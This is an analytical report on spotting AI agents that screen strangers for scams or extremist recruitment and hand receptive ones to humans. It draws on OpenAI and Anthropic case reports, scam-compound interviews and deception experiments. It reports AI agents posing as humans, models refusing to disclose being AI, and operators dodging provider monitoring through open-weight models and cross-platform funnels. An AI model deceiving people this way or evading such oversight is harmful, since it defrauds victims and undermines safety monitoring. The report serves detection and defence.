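# Detecting AI agents used as first-stage recruiters in staged persuasion funnels

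## How a staged persuasion funnel works and who can observe it

A staged persuasion funnel is a process of contacting many people, keeping those who are receptive and moving them step by step towards a major commitment, such as making a large payment or joining a violent group. The first-stage recruiter makes or receives the first contact and decides who goes on to the next stage. This recruiter used to be a person but can now be an AI agent, which is software built on a large language model. The agent holds the conversation by itself, following instructions from its operator, the person or group that set it up.

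The best-documented funnels of this kind are romance-baiting scams, or "pig butchering". A stranger strikes up a friendship or romance by text and, weeks later, steers the other person into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Extremist groups could use the same design. In *Automating Extremism*, Grabina (2023) summarises a paper in which Mantello, Ho and Podoletz warn that bots can pick out susceptible people and connect them with human recruiters, but the summary gives no documented case of such a handover.

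In a hypothetical case, an operator's agent uses ten accounts on a social network to send a friendly opening message to 10,000 people, and 400 reply. The agent chats with each of them for a few days, asks about work, family and savings, and stops answering 360 who seem too poor, too busy or too wary. It invites the other 40 to continue on a messaging app, where a human takes over under the same name and, unlike the agent, asks for money. Receptivity screening is the stage in which the agent asks the 400 questions and judges from their replies how open each person is to later persuasion. The handoff is the point where the human takes over.

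### Why screening is worth automating

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders of scam compounds and maps the roles of about 300 staff in one division in Myanmar. Of these staff, 87% handled first contact and trust-building, and the other 13% handled money, technology and management. The low-level work was repetitive, scripted and mostly done in text, so it is well suited to a language model. Screening alone accounts for less than the 87%, which also covers weeks of daily chat with people who had already passed. To decide who got those weeks of chat, workers had to learn a person's job, age, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations, and the team dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept voicing doubts.

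The economics of these funnels predate language models. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats scamming as a classification problem, because most people will never pay, every serious attempt takes effort, and the scammer can't tell in advance who will pay. If a share *d* of the population would each yield a net gain *G*, and a failed attempt costs *C*, then pursuing everybody is profitable only when *d* is larger than *C*/(*G* + *C*). Suppose the 40 people in the invented case are the only ones of the 10,000 who would ever pay. Then *d* is 0.4%, and working through all 10,000 by hand is profitable only if one success yields a net gain of more than 249 times the cost of one failure. Among the 400 who replied, *d* is 10%, so the gain only has to be more than 9 times that cost.

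Herley used this reasoning to explain why emails about West African riches are so far-fetched. The absurdity repels all but the most gullible, so the scammer wastes little time on the rest. An AI agent can bring the cost of an early conversation close to zero. The operator can then talk to everyone who replies, and has less need for a conspicuous first message to filter them. A detector would therefore probably have more conversations to examine, with blander openings. But when Gressel and colleagues did their interviews, insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than access to a commercial model through its API, the connection that lets software use it.

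### Where the handoff falls

Researchers have divided romance fraud into stages since at least 2009. *Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review, identifies Whitty's five-stage model as the most cited. Whitty's model follows the victim's experience, from an ideal dating profile to the discovery of the fraud, and no stage marks a handover from one scammer to another. Two newer models are more useful for identifying the stage at which an AI agent works. Gressel and colleagues name the stages hook, line and sinker. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), a case study of a fake-job scam, introduced ping, zing and sting.

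| | Hook, line, sinker | Ping, zing, sting |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Hook: mass messages, early filtering, a move to an encrypted app | Ping: cold contact by text message, social media post or advertisement |
| Trust | Line: weeks or months of frequent personal messages | Zing: messages meant to stir attraction, excitement or fear |
| Money | Sinker: a fake investment platform, small early winnings, growing demands | Sting: deposits, fees or investments |
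| Handoff | End of the line | No fixed place; during the zing in one documented operation |

The rows match closely, but hook, line and sinker describes a division of labour, while ping, zing and sting sorts messages by purpose. In the first model, low-level workers handle the hook and the line, and must pass a person to senior staff once they have won that person's trust. OpenAI pieced the second together from scammers' use of ChatGPT and from traces elsewhere. It has no separate step for screening, and a single text message can be ping and zing at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Operation Date Bait, in which an AI "receptionist" sent people to the messaging service Telegram at the end of the ping, and the handoff to a "mentor" came partway through the zing. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) extended the sting from money to valuable information,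 which brings the model a little closer to funnels that end in some other commitment.

The agent's part of the conversation may last weeks or only a few messages. A detector that needs a long conversation could work when the handoff comes late, but would be useless against an agent that passes people on after a short exchange.

### Why the first stage looks innocent

In the invented case, 360 of the agent's 400 conversations end without a request, and the other 40 end with an invitation to another app. Questions about a person's job, town and hobbies are ordinary small talk, and on a dating site it would be stranger not to ask them. Gressel and colleagues warn that because a human will probably handle the extraction, the company whose model writes the early messages "may not see any red flags at all".

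Scammers also deliberately spread the process over several services. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) describes one attempt by a criminal scam centre in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write a text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat, quickly directed the person to Telegram, asked them to like TikTok videos, and then asked for a deposit into a cryptocurrency account. Meta says each service gets "only a limited view into the entire scam".

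Lawful outreach can work the same way. OpenAI likened Date Bait's workflow to a cold-outreach sales program. The US military once used a chatbot, Sergeant Star, to handle traffic on its recruitment website by answering questions about scholarships, training and careers. A sales agent that asks thousands of prospects whether they are interested and passes the keen ones to a human colleague follows the same steps as the agent in the invented case. The two cases differ in what the human asks for afterwards and in whether the people contacted know whom they are dealing with.

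### Who sees what

Each of the 400 people who reply sees their own conversation in full. For the 40 who are handed off to a human, that includes everything after the handoff, which may be hidden from every company involved. But none of the 400 can see the other 399 conversations, and if the chat keeps the same name and photograph, the 40 may not be able to tell that a human has replaced the agent.

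The platform, here the social network, can see how old the ten accounts are, how many strangers they write to, and how few answer. Where it can read messages, it can also compare the text sent to all 10,000 recipients, including the 9,600 who never replied. It can no longer observe the 40 people once they leave the network.

When a messaging app uses end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* states that the company has "no ability to see the content of messages" encrypted this way. WhatsApp can still act on accounts, and in the first half of 2025 it banned over 6.8 million that it linked to scam centres. Meta reports that it caught accounts before the centres had used them. A newer feature, Scam Alert, runs on the recipient's phone, where it checks incoming messages from people outside the user's contacts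 and shows a private warning. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026) dates the feature to late August. Meta says it learns a message's contents only if the user chooses to report or share the message.

For many victims, the platform where contact begins is also the messaging app, so there may be no readable first stage on a social network. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024) collected victims' accounts of how contact began. WhatsApp came up 508 times, Instagram 201 times, Telegram 198 times and the dating app Tinder 95 times.

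Unlike the other observers, the model provider (the company that serves the language model) receives the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the agent's conversations side by side. But an operator can send the same greeting 10,000 times without a model, and in the "Wrong Number" case the routine early messages on WhatsApp apparently did not come from OpenAI's models. The provider might therefore see 400 conversations but not the greetings that went unanswered. It also does not see what the human says after the handoff, unless the human uses the same provider's model to write or translate.

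How far back a provider can look also varies. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, but it exempts some approved customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, while its existing checks for exempt customers judge each interaction separately. In August 2026 the company previewed a system meant to close that gap without giving its staff access to the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead required 30 days' retention from business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Being able to review interactions together matters more for detecting a funnel than for detecting most abuse, because a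 single screening conversation may contain nothing wrong.

An operator can also keep the model's provider from observing the funnel by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing its use. The people contacted and the platform still see what they saw before, but only the operator can see the instructions and the collected conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a user who had ChatGPT debug code for a social-media surveillance tool. The code mostly referred to one of Meta's downloadable Llama models, and OpenAI could not tell whether or where anyone had run it. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This lag offers little protection against automated recruiters, because small talk and a few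 screening questions hardly require the newest model.

Companies can pool what they see. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp.

### Three questions and four measures

"Detecting" a first-stage recruiter can mean answering any of three questions, and a good answer to one may be worth little for the others.

Knowing whether an account is an AI is not enough to tell whether it is harmful. In the invented case, an AI runs the account until the handoff, and the harm begins after a human takes over. Honest customer-service bots are also AIs, and some compound workers type by hand. Many cases are mixed, because workers paste in replies that a model has drafted. Even a close look may not show who or what is replying. *The Imitation Game* (2025), a study of chat-based cybercrime, leaves open whether one seller used a bot for first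 replies and a human for interested customers, or let a language model manage the conversation.

The evidence that a conversation is manipulative is in its text, but it may appear late. A fair reader would find most of the agent's 400 conversations friendly, because the agent dropped most people before it had any reason to press them.

*Is this deployment a recruiting operation?* A deployment is the agent together with its instructions, accounts and all its conversations. The signs are patterns across many chats: the agent asks hundreds of strangers the same questions, stops talking to most of them and sends a few to the same place. This question fits the threat best, but answering it requires the widest view of the agent's activity, and even a correct yes doesn't rule out a lawful sales team.

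The same four numbers describe a detector's performance, whichever question it is used to answer. Suppose 40,000 conversations between strangers begin on the social network in a week, and 400 of them belong to the funnel. A detector flags 716 of the 40,000.

| | Funnel conversations | Innocent conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 396 | 716 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 39,204 | 39,284 |
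| Total | 400 | 39,600 | 40,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are recruitment conversations, here 400 of 40,000, or 1%. The true positive rate is the share of recruitment conversations that the detector flags, 320 of 400, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of other conversations that it flags, 396 of 39,600, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are recruitment conversations, 320 of 716, or about 45%. Although the detector wrongly flags only 1% of other conversations, more than half of its flags are wrong, and a lower base rate would reduce its precision further.

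The figures also depend on whether one counts conversations or accounts. The 400 funnel conversations come from ten accounts, so a detector that flagged one conversation from each account would have a true positive rate of 2.5% by conversation and 100% by account.

Published figures do not always follow these definitions. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters and used the label "FPR" for the share of flags that were wrong. In the table above, that share is 55%, while the false positive rate is 1%.

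## Documented operations that used AI at first contact

The closest documented match to an AI first-stage recruiter is Operation Date Bait, a romance scam targeting Indonesian men that OpenAI described in February 2026. Insiders from scam compounds report a less automated arrangement, in which human workers hold the conversations and use ChatGPT to help them write. Anthropic has published several more cases that contain only some parts of a staged persuasion funnel. There is much less evidence for extremist groups, and most of it concerns other uses of AI.

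### Operation Date Bait

OpenAI traced the scam to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, and banned them. It judged that the activity very likely came from Cambodia. The evidence included a few users who identified themselves to ChatGPT as scam workers there, for instance by giving "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice.

The operators reached men through paid social media adverts rather than by messaging strangers. They had ChatGPT write the promotional texts for "Klub Romantis", a fake dating and escort service, and used keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining" to target Indonesian men interested in luxury. A man who followed the link reached a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked him to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a promotional code and a tracking link, which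 shows its owner where a visitor came from.

It is less clear who was talking on Telegram, because OpenAI describes a mixture of human workers using ChatGPT and automation through the API. The receptionist persona continued the conversation in increasingly romantic and sexual language and invited the man to join dating platforms called "LoveCode" and "SexAction". There he found profiles of supposedly available women and AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on finishing "missions" and winning prizes.

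Once the receptionist had won his trust, a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a "VIP card", paying to support a "chosen girl" in a competition, or putting down a hotel deposit. In the last stage, which they called the "kill", the scammers invented fees to collect one larger sum. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a nonexistent data-processing error and promised a bonus in return. When a victim had paid as much as he could, the workers blocked him and marked the case as closed.

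The scam operation had departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team", and staff routinely handed victims over to colleagues. Staff used ChatGPT to track their performance and write daily reports that gave each victim's status, the staff in charge and an estimate of the final sum. Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers also relied on it to understand each other.

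Date Bait has an AI agent at first contact, a human who takes over, and a costly commitment at the end. Receptivity screening fits least well. OpenAI describes the chatbot offering a menu of preferences, but not asking about a man's finances or turning anyone away. Most of the sorting probably happened without conversation. The keywords selected men likely to have money, and anyone who clicked on an escort advert and then moved to Telegram had already shown interest.

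OpenAI introduces the scam as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but it is more careful when discussing impact, because its main source is what the scammers typed. Their inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and staff reporting to a supervisor may well inflate such numbers. It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed. OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts were a key reason people engaged, so a human receptionist might have done just as well.

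OpenAI calls this combination of an automated chatbot and manual prompting unusual. OpenAI also describes a simpler use in Operation False Witness, another scam that very likely ran from Cambodia. The operators posed as law firms that could recover money people had lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets on private messaging apps, so a human was involved in the conversation from the start.

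### Inside the scam compounds

Most of what insiders told Gressel and colleagues resembles False Witness more than Date Bait. The team interviewed 145 people between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and took notes instead of recordings for safety. Two researchers independently coded a shared subset of the interviews, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

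The 87% figure comes from the team's reconstruction of the Myanmar division, which used insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched, and staffing data that personnel employees confirmed. Other divisions may have a different balance, and the team identified more than 500 suspected compounds across Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Interviewees consistently described low-level workers handling both early stages, so this division of labour has wider support than the figure.

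Those workers screened for money, which they inferred partly from a person's lifestyle and assets, and for susceptibility to manipulation, taking loneliness and eagerness for connection as promising signs. Most of the filtering took place at first contact and early in trust-building, but someone who failed to form an emotional bond could still be dropped later. A Malaysian trafficking victim explained that once a worker had the key facts, "the team will decide if we continue with that person". Collecting the answers and judging them were separate jobs, so an operator could automate either without the other.

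In late 2024 the researchers added questions about AI. All 34 insiders who answered them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty had instructions to connect through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Management told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

| Practice | Share of the 34 interviewees | What the worker did |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing and translating | 75% or more | Pasted in a rough text and asked for a certain tone or language |
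| Drafting replies | 75% or more | Pasted in the victim's messages and asked for an answer |
| Varying the greeting | Under 35% | Generated many versions of a "wrong number" opening |
| Sharing prompts | Under 35% | Reused instructions that management had found to work |
| Parallel chats | Under 35% | Generated replies to several victims at once |

The 34 had left or could speak safely, and some may have worked in the same place, so they were not a random sample of compound workers. Their unanimous answer is good evidence that using ChatGPT was common, but weak evidence for any exact share. Had the sample been random, the same answer would put the true share of users above roughly 90%, with 95% confidence.

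The documented cases are evidence of AI assisting workers far more than of AI agents acting on their own. In routine use, a worker copied text into ChatGPT and copied the result back, so a person read each message and could decide whether to spend more time on the victim. Gressel and colleagues mention reports that some groups had automated first contact, and say that automation of this stage and of early trust-building increased over the last year of their study. They received no reports of a language model handling all of trust-building or an entire scam.

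Insiders named cost as the main barrier to automation in the compounds. The technology was probably capable enough, since an AI agent earned more trust than trained human partners in the team's week-long experiment. Some syndicates had AI specialists and software teams working on automation, so they could quickly shift work from people to agents as models become cheaper.

In all 145 accounts, senior people handled the last stage. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. They have to improvise when a victim resists, while also managing a fake investment platform and moving the money. Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep doing this work even after the earlier stages are automated. If they are right, high-value scams will usually still involve a handoff from AI to a person.

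### Anthropic's scam cases

In two of Anthropic's cases from 2025, human recruiters used AI to help them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a group that posed as hiring managers from real companies and targeted job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. Its members asked Claude to rewrite their clumsy English as a native speaker would and used it to prepare interview questions. Anthropic did not confirm that anyone fell for the scheme.

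The other case involved a ready-made product, a Telegram bot described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The bot offered several AI models, and its marketing was aimed at romance scammers. It presented Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies, while other models produced images for profiles. A scammer could, for example, ask the bot for a compliment to send to a potential victim. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, a figure that counts its customers and not the people they wrote to, and Anthropic does not say how many of those customers were running scams. The bot wrote the messages, but a human still had to choose a target, send each message and judge the reply.

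A network of fake dating apps was far more automated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes it to an app studio in China that built more than 20 apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The average was at most about 94 messages per person, well beyond a greeting.

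The remaining profiles belonged to real people the studio had hired as gig workers. They did things Claude could not, such as appearing on live video calls or following users back on social media, which helped persuade users that the apps were genuine. Another model suggested three replies for each message, and the worker tapped one. The studio paid the workers for each message, call and follow.

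This is the largest deployment of AI at first contact among these cases, but it is hardly a staged funnel. Users spent money on in-app coins to keep matching and chatting, so the studio was selling the conversation itself. Anthropic describes no closer who took over to ask for a large sum. The software did sort users to some extent, by tracking those who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, but it did so to manage their doubts rather than to select people for a next stage.

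The dating apps also show that not every operation works like the compounds. An operator needs a skilled human at the end when one victim may hand over his savings and a single mistake would lose them. The dating apps collect small payments automatically, so no human has to ask for money. A detector that relies on spotting a handoff to a human would miss this kind of operation.

### Espionage and political influence

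Outside fraud, the case most like a staged funnel is an operation against Uyghurs in Syria that Anthropic links to the Chinese government. The actor wanted to recruit paid informants who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. It first used other software to collect messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. It then used Claude to help profile people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, and to score candidates by how approachable they seemed.

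The actor did not speak Arabic. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and advised on the conversation. It then formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handoff to a case officer, the intelligence employee who manages an informant. Claude refused some requests, including one for covert interrogation.

This operation had all the stages of the funnel, but in a different order from the scams. The sorting came before first contact and used messages that people had written to others, so candidates never had to answer a screening question, and the later conversation could have contained nothing that looked like screening. A human also stayed in charge of the exchange, with Claude as writer and adviser. The evidence for the last step is weak because Anthropic only suspects the handoff and has low confidence that the actor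 was a contractor for Chinese state security.

In another case, the AI did hold conversations under a false identity. Anthropic links this operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and to its political front. The operators had a shared AI agent copy a real activist's Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. The network analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

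Anthropic's account of the case describes no one who joined anything and no human recruiter who took over from the agent, although its heading includes the word "recruit" and profiling people through conversation is close to receptivity screening. The contacts already knew the activist, so the agent relied on existing relationships rather than approaching strangers. Such an agent would not need to write to thousands of people, so counting unanswered messages would reveal little about it.

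In 2025, Anthropic reported on an influence-as-a-service business that had almost no funnel. The operator ran more than 100 bot accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for paying clients in several countries. It used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, based on the account's political persona. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. The operation aimed to expose users steadily to moderate political views, and it did not select receptive individuals or pass them on to anyone. The case matters because the operator left the choice of whom to engage, as well as the wording, to a model.

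The cases separate clearly when one asks who did the talking.

| Operation | Who talked to the targets | Sorting of people | Handoff to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | AI chatbot, then a mixture of AI and humans | Targeted adverts, menu of preferences | To a "mentor" |
| Scam compounds | Humans using ChatGPT, with some automation | Questions about money and personal life | To senior staff |
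| Dating apps | AI personas and gig workers | Tracking of suspicious users | None known |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | A human using Claude | Profiles and approachability scores | Suspected, to a case officer |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | AI agent | Psychological profiles | None known |
| Influence as a service | AI-directed bot accounts | None known | None known |

Date Bait is the only one of these operations in which an AI agent clearly made first contact and a human later took over. The operations with the most thorough screening, in the compounds and in Syria, still had a human running the conversation. An agent that screens strangers in depth and then hands them to a human would combine features found separately in these operations. The record contains no evidence that combining them would be hard.

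### Extremist groups

In July 2025, Jonathan Hall, the UK government's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, told Parliament that the popularity of sex chatbots was a sign that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic". Hall had tested the idea on Character.AI, an app on which users create AI personas and talk to them. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) reports that one persona, described by its creator as a senior commander of Islamic State, glorified the group and tried to recruit him. Hall also briefly set up his own Osama bin Laden persona, which readily professed extremist beliefs.

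The test showed that a chatbot on a popular app would play the part of a recruiter, but not that a terrorist group had built one. The creator of the commander seems to have meant it as satire or provocation, and Hall was careful not to claim that the threat had already arrived. He also sought out the persona himself, and there was no sign of a human recruiter behind it to whom it could have passed him.

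Allen, writing for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, takes the warning seriously but argues that people's desire for romance with chatbots is weak evidence of whether terrorists will build chatbots or whether recruits will respond to them. Allen thinks criminal practice is a better guide, because fraudsters and hackers already have their own chatbots, such as FraudGPT and Love-GPT, and a capable extremist group could build one too.

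In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow after weeks of conversation with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which had allegedly indulged his fantasy of being an assassin. In December 2025 Allen considered this the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalise himself towards political violence, though a case before the French courts appeared similar. Chail's chatbot was a commercial product with no group behind it, and the case involved no screening or handoff.

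Allen also tried Character.AI, where a persona modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola named the Australian National Socialist Network as a suitable place to start. Another, built around far-right memes, endorsed several real organisations. Directing someone to an existing group is the closest this material comes to a handoff, but it falls well short of one because Allen found no evidence that genuine extremists had made the personas, and nothing indicates that the groups expected referrals.

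A chatbot on such an app can also recruit only people who come to it. Allen regards this as a real limit until extremist personas can seek out users in large numbers, and doubts whether they could withstand efforts by platforms and authorities to remove them. In Date Bait, criminals used adverts to bring people to the chatbot. A violent group would probably find it harder than a fake dating service to place adverts for what it offers.

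Before Hall's report, Mantello, Ho and Podoletz had warned about bots that pass people to human recruiters, but Grabina's summary of their warning adds no documented case. At the end of 2025, Allen concluded that terrorist chatbots "remain more a spectre than a reality".

Research from 2026 documents many extremist uses of AI, but mostly for purposes other than first contact. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) describes a study of four types of movement, all of which used AI to make or edit images and video. Supporters of Islamic State favoured lions, horses and masked fighters, and largely avoided gore that might trigger moderation. The extreme right produced memes that placed mass murderers in cute or banal scenes, some of which drew many thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok. Such propaganda may attract people at the very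 top of a funnel, but it doesn't involve questioning or sorting them.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which the attackers had support from chatbots. It covers operational use, meaning help with preparing an attack, and excludes propaganda. Because the sample consists of people who already intended violence, it cannot show how they came to hold their views or whether an AI agent had ever approached them.

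ICCT also cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants described using chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics, and reports that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on generative AI. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) says Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and daily operations. These groups are evidently able to adopt the technology and willing to organise its use.

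None of this evidence includes a confirmed case in which an extremist group used AI to screen people and then handed the receptive ones to a human recruiter, but that does not prove that no such case exists. VOX-Pol's published findings concern pictures and video, ICCT examined a selection of plots, and Hall and Allen tested personas that anyone could have made. A study designed to find AI recruiters would need a different starting point, such as interviews with people who had joined a group and could say who first wrote to them.

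The scam cases may be an early indication of what extremists will do. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, argues that cybercriminals are behind the most sophisticated and scalable harms from AI, and that the boundary between them and violent extremists is eroding. However, VOX-Pol found that the same AI capability can have very different uses and risks depending on who adopts it. A scam compound wants many victims and can tolerate losing most of them, whereas a clandestine group may want only a few recruits, and a mistaken handoff could introduce it to a police informant. Such a group might well prefer to have a human judge people from the beginning.

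### The operations nobody caught

Companies' case reports contain only operations that someone found, so readers can't tell from them what share went unnoticed. For example, a model provider that discovers ten recruitment funnels in a year has caught 83% of them if operators ran 12 in total, but only 1% if they ran 1,000. The ten case reports would be the same either way.

The reports also do not include case studies of mistaken bans. A provider that bans a scam network may also have banned a sales company or a companion app whose traffic looked similar. Without a record of these errors, readers cannot calculate the false positive rate or the precision of whatever method led to the ban.

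Companies also select which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity. It chose its earlier examples because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, although it also called them representative of broader patterns. A routine scam that uses an ordinary chatbot is less likely to be published, even if there are hundreds like it. The number of published cases is therefore weak evidence of how common each method is, and a rise in cases involving AI agents could reflect what investigators found interesting.

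Careless operators are probably also easier to find. Date Bait's staff had ChatGPT write reports on their victims and told it about their own jobs. An operator who used a model only for the conversations and kept the accounts in a spreadsheet would have left OpenAI much less evidence. The published cases may therefore overstate how much operators usually reveal to a model and record with it.

Banning an operation early can keep investigators from learning its purpose, because the stage that would have revealed it never happens. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform and had created more than 255 synthetic social media identities. An older brochure from the suspected vendor described using fake accounts to infiltrate private groups. Anthropic stopped the work at the pilot stage, found no evidence that later stages had reached real targets,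 and could not confirm what the identities were meant to do. If a recruitment funnel were stopped equally early, investigators would find an agent chatting with strangers but no handoff from which to infer its purpose.

Banning a network later can reveal more about how it operates, but it also gives the network time to contact more people. The dating-app personas had talked with at least 25,000 people in the two weeks that Anthropic describes. A tally of disrupted operations would count that network as one success, the same as a network that lost its accounts on the first day. Judging early detection requires knowing the time from launch to ban and the number of people who reached the costly stage of the funnel, and case reports rarely give either.

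The interviews by Gressel and colleagues offer a partial check, because the researchers found their subjects through charities and survivors rather than through a company's detection of their accounts. All 34 insiders who discussed AI reported using ChatGPT every day. OpenAI may have banned many of their accounts during that time, and the workers may have opened new ones, but any bans did not stop them from using ChatGPT daily.

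## Controlled tests of whether people, models and filters notice

Unlike case reports, experiments can show how often an AI agent goes unnoticed, because the researchers know from the start which conversations involve an AI. Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed the scam-compound insiders, found that in most cases people did not notice that a chat partner was an AI, models did not disclose it when asked, and commercial filters did not flag romance-baiting conversations. The models and filters they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so any newer tests matter.

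### A week of chat with an AI

The team told 22 volunteers they were in a study of how people form relationships online, and had each of them text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that made its timing and style resemble casual texting. The volunteers did not know that an AI was involved. They had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, in text only. Both partners followed a seven-day plan the team had based on scam playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

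Afterwards, the volunteers rated both partners on questionnaires about trust and connection. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7 times in 1,000. The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The gap in perceived reliability did not meet the usual 0.05 standard (p = 0.076).

On the last day, each partner asked every volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). The comparison is weak because the partners recommended different apps under different pretexts, the AI had brought up its app two days earlier, and the numbers are small. An exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people said yes to both partners.

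Some volunteers briefly doubted that their partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. When the AI agent forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, the volunteer accepted a simple excuse. One volunteer asked the partner outright whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

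The team then told the volunteers that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Of the 22 volunteers, 20 chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people who learned there was an AI reinterpreted earlier oddities as signs of one. Hindsight bias can explain the volunteers' confidence but not their accuracy, because if the AI had left no usable traces, they would have picked the human partner just as often. They apparently had the evidence all week but had no reason to look for it.

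The volunteers had a human partner for comparison and knew that exactly one of the two was an AI. A person with one new contact has neither advantage, so the result doesn't show that a warning would let people spot an AI nine times out of ten. The study also can't show how often people warned about AI impostors would wrongly accuse a human.

The sample came from a university community and its networks, and most of the volunteers had degrees. Gressel and colleagues expect such people to be more digitally literate than typical victims. If they are right, the agent might fool others even more easily. But other features of the study helped the AI. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had less reason to be wary than with a stranger. The daily minimum kept the volunteers talking, whereas many targets of a cold message never reply or soon drop out. The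 experiment is therefore better evidence about building trust than about first contact. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left early, citing time or lack of interest, but a partner who seemed odd may have put some of them off.

The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary university jobs. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which suggests that they found the humans less engaging. Experienced scam workers would probably have done better, so the trust scores show only that the AI outscored briefly trained amateurs. The finding that volunteers failed to detect the AI depends much less on the human partners' skill.

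### Asking the model directly

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a suspicious person could detect an AI by asking. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five questions that an ordinary user might ask an online partner, repeating each question 20 times per model. All three models were instructed to keep a human persona, and none disclosed being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

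*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that whether a model discloses that it is an AI depends heavily on its instructions. The study put 20 versions of the question to six text models under 35 system prompts. Most models almost always disclosed when given the role of a helpful assistant, but most did so less than half the time when given a name and an age. When the system prompt told a model to hide being an AI, the rate stayed below 25% even with an added rule that it must always disclose when asked.

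*RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the same institute, tested 17 text models on questions written by members of the public. Each model had a role to play but no instruction about disclosure. Disclosure rates on direct questions ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among OpenAI's models, they ranged from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for the newer GPT-5.1. Some newer models disclose much more often, as long as the operator doesn't instruct them otherwise.

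The benchmark's researchers then took the three best text models and the three best speech models and varied the instructions.

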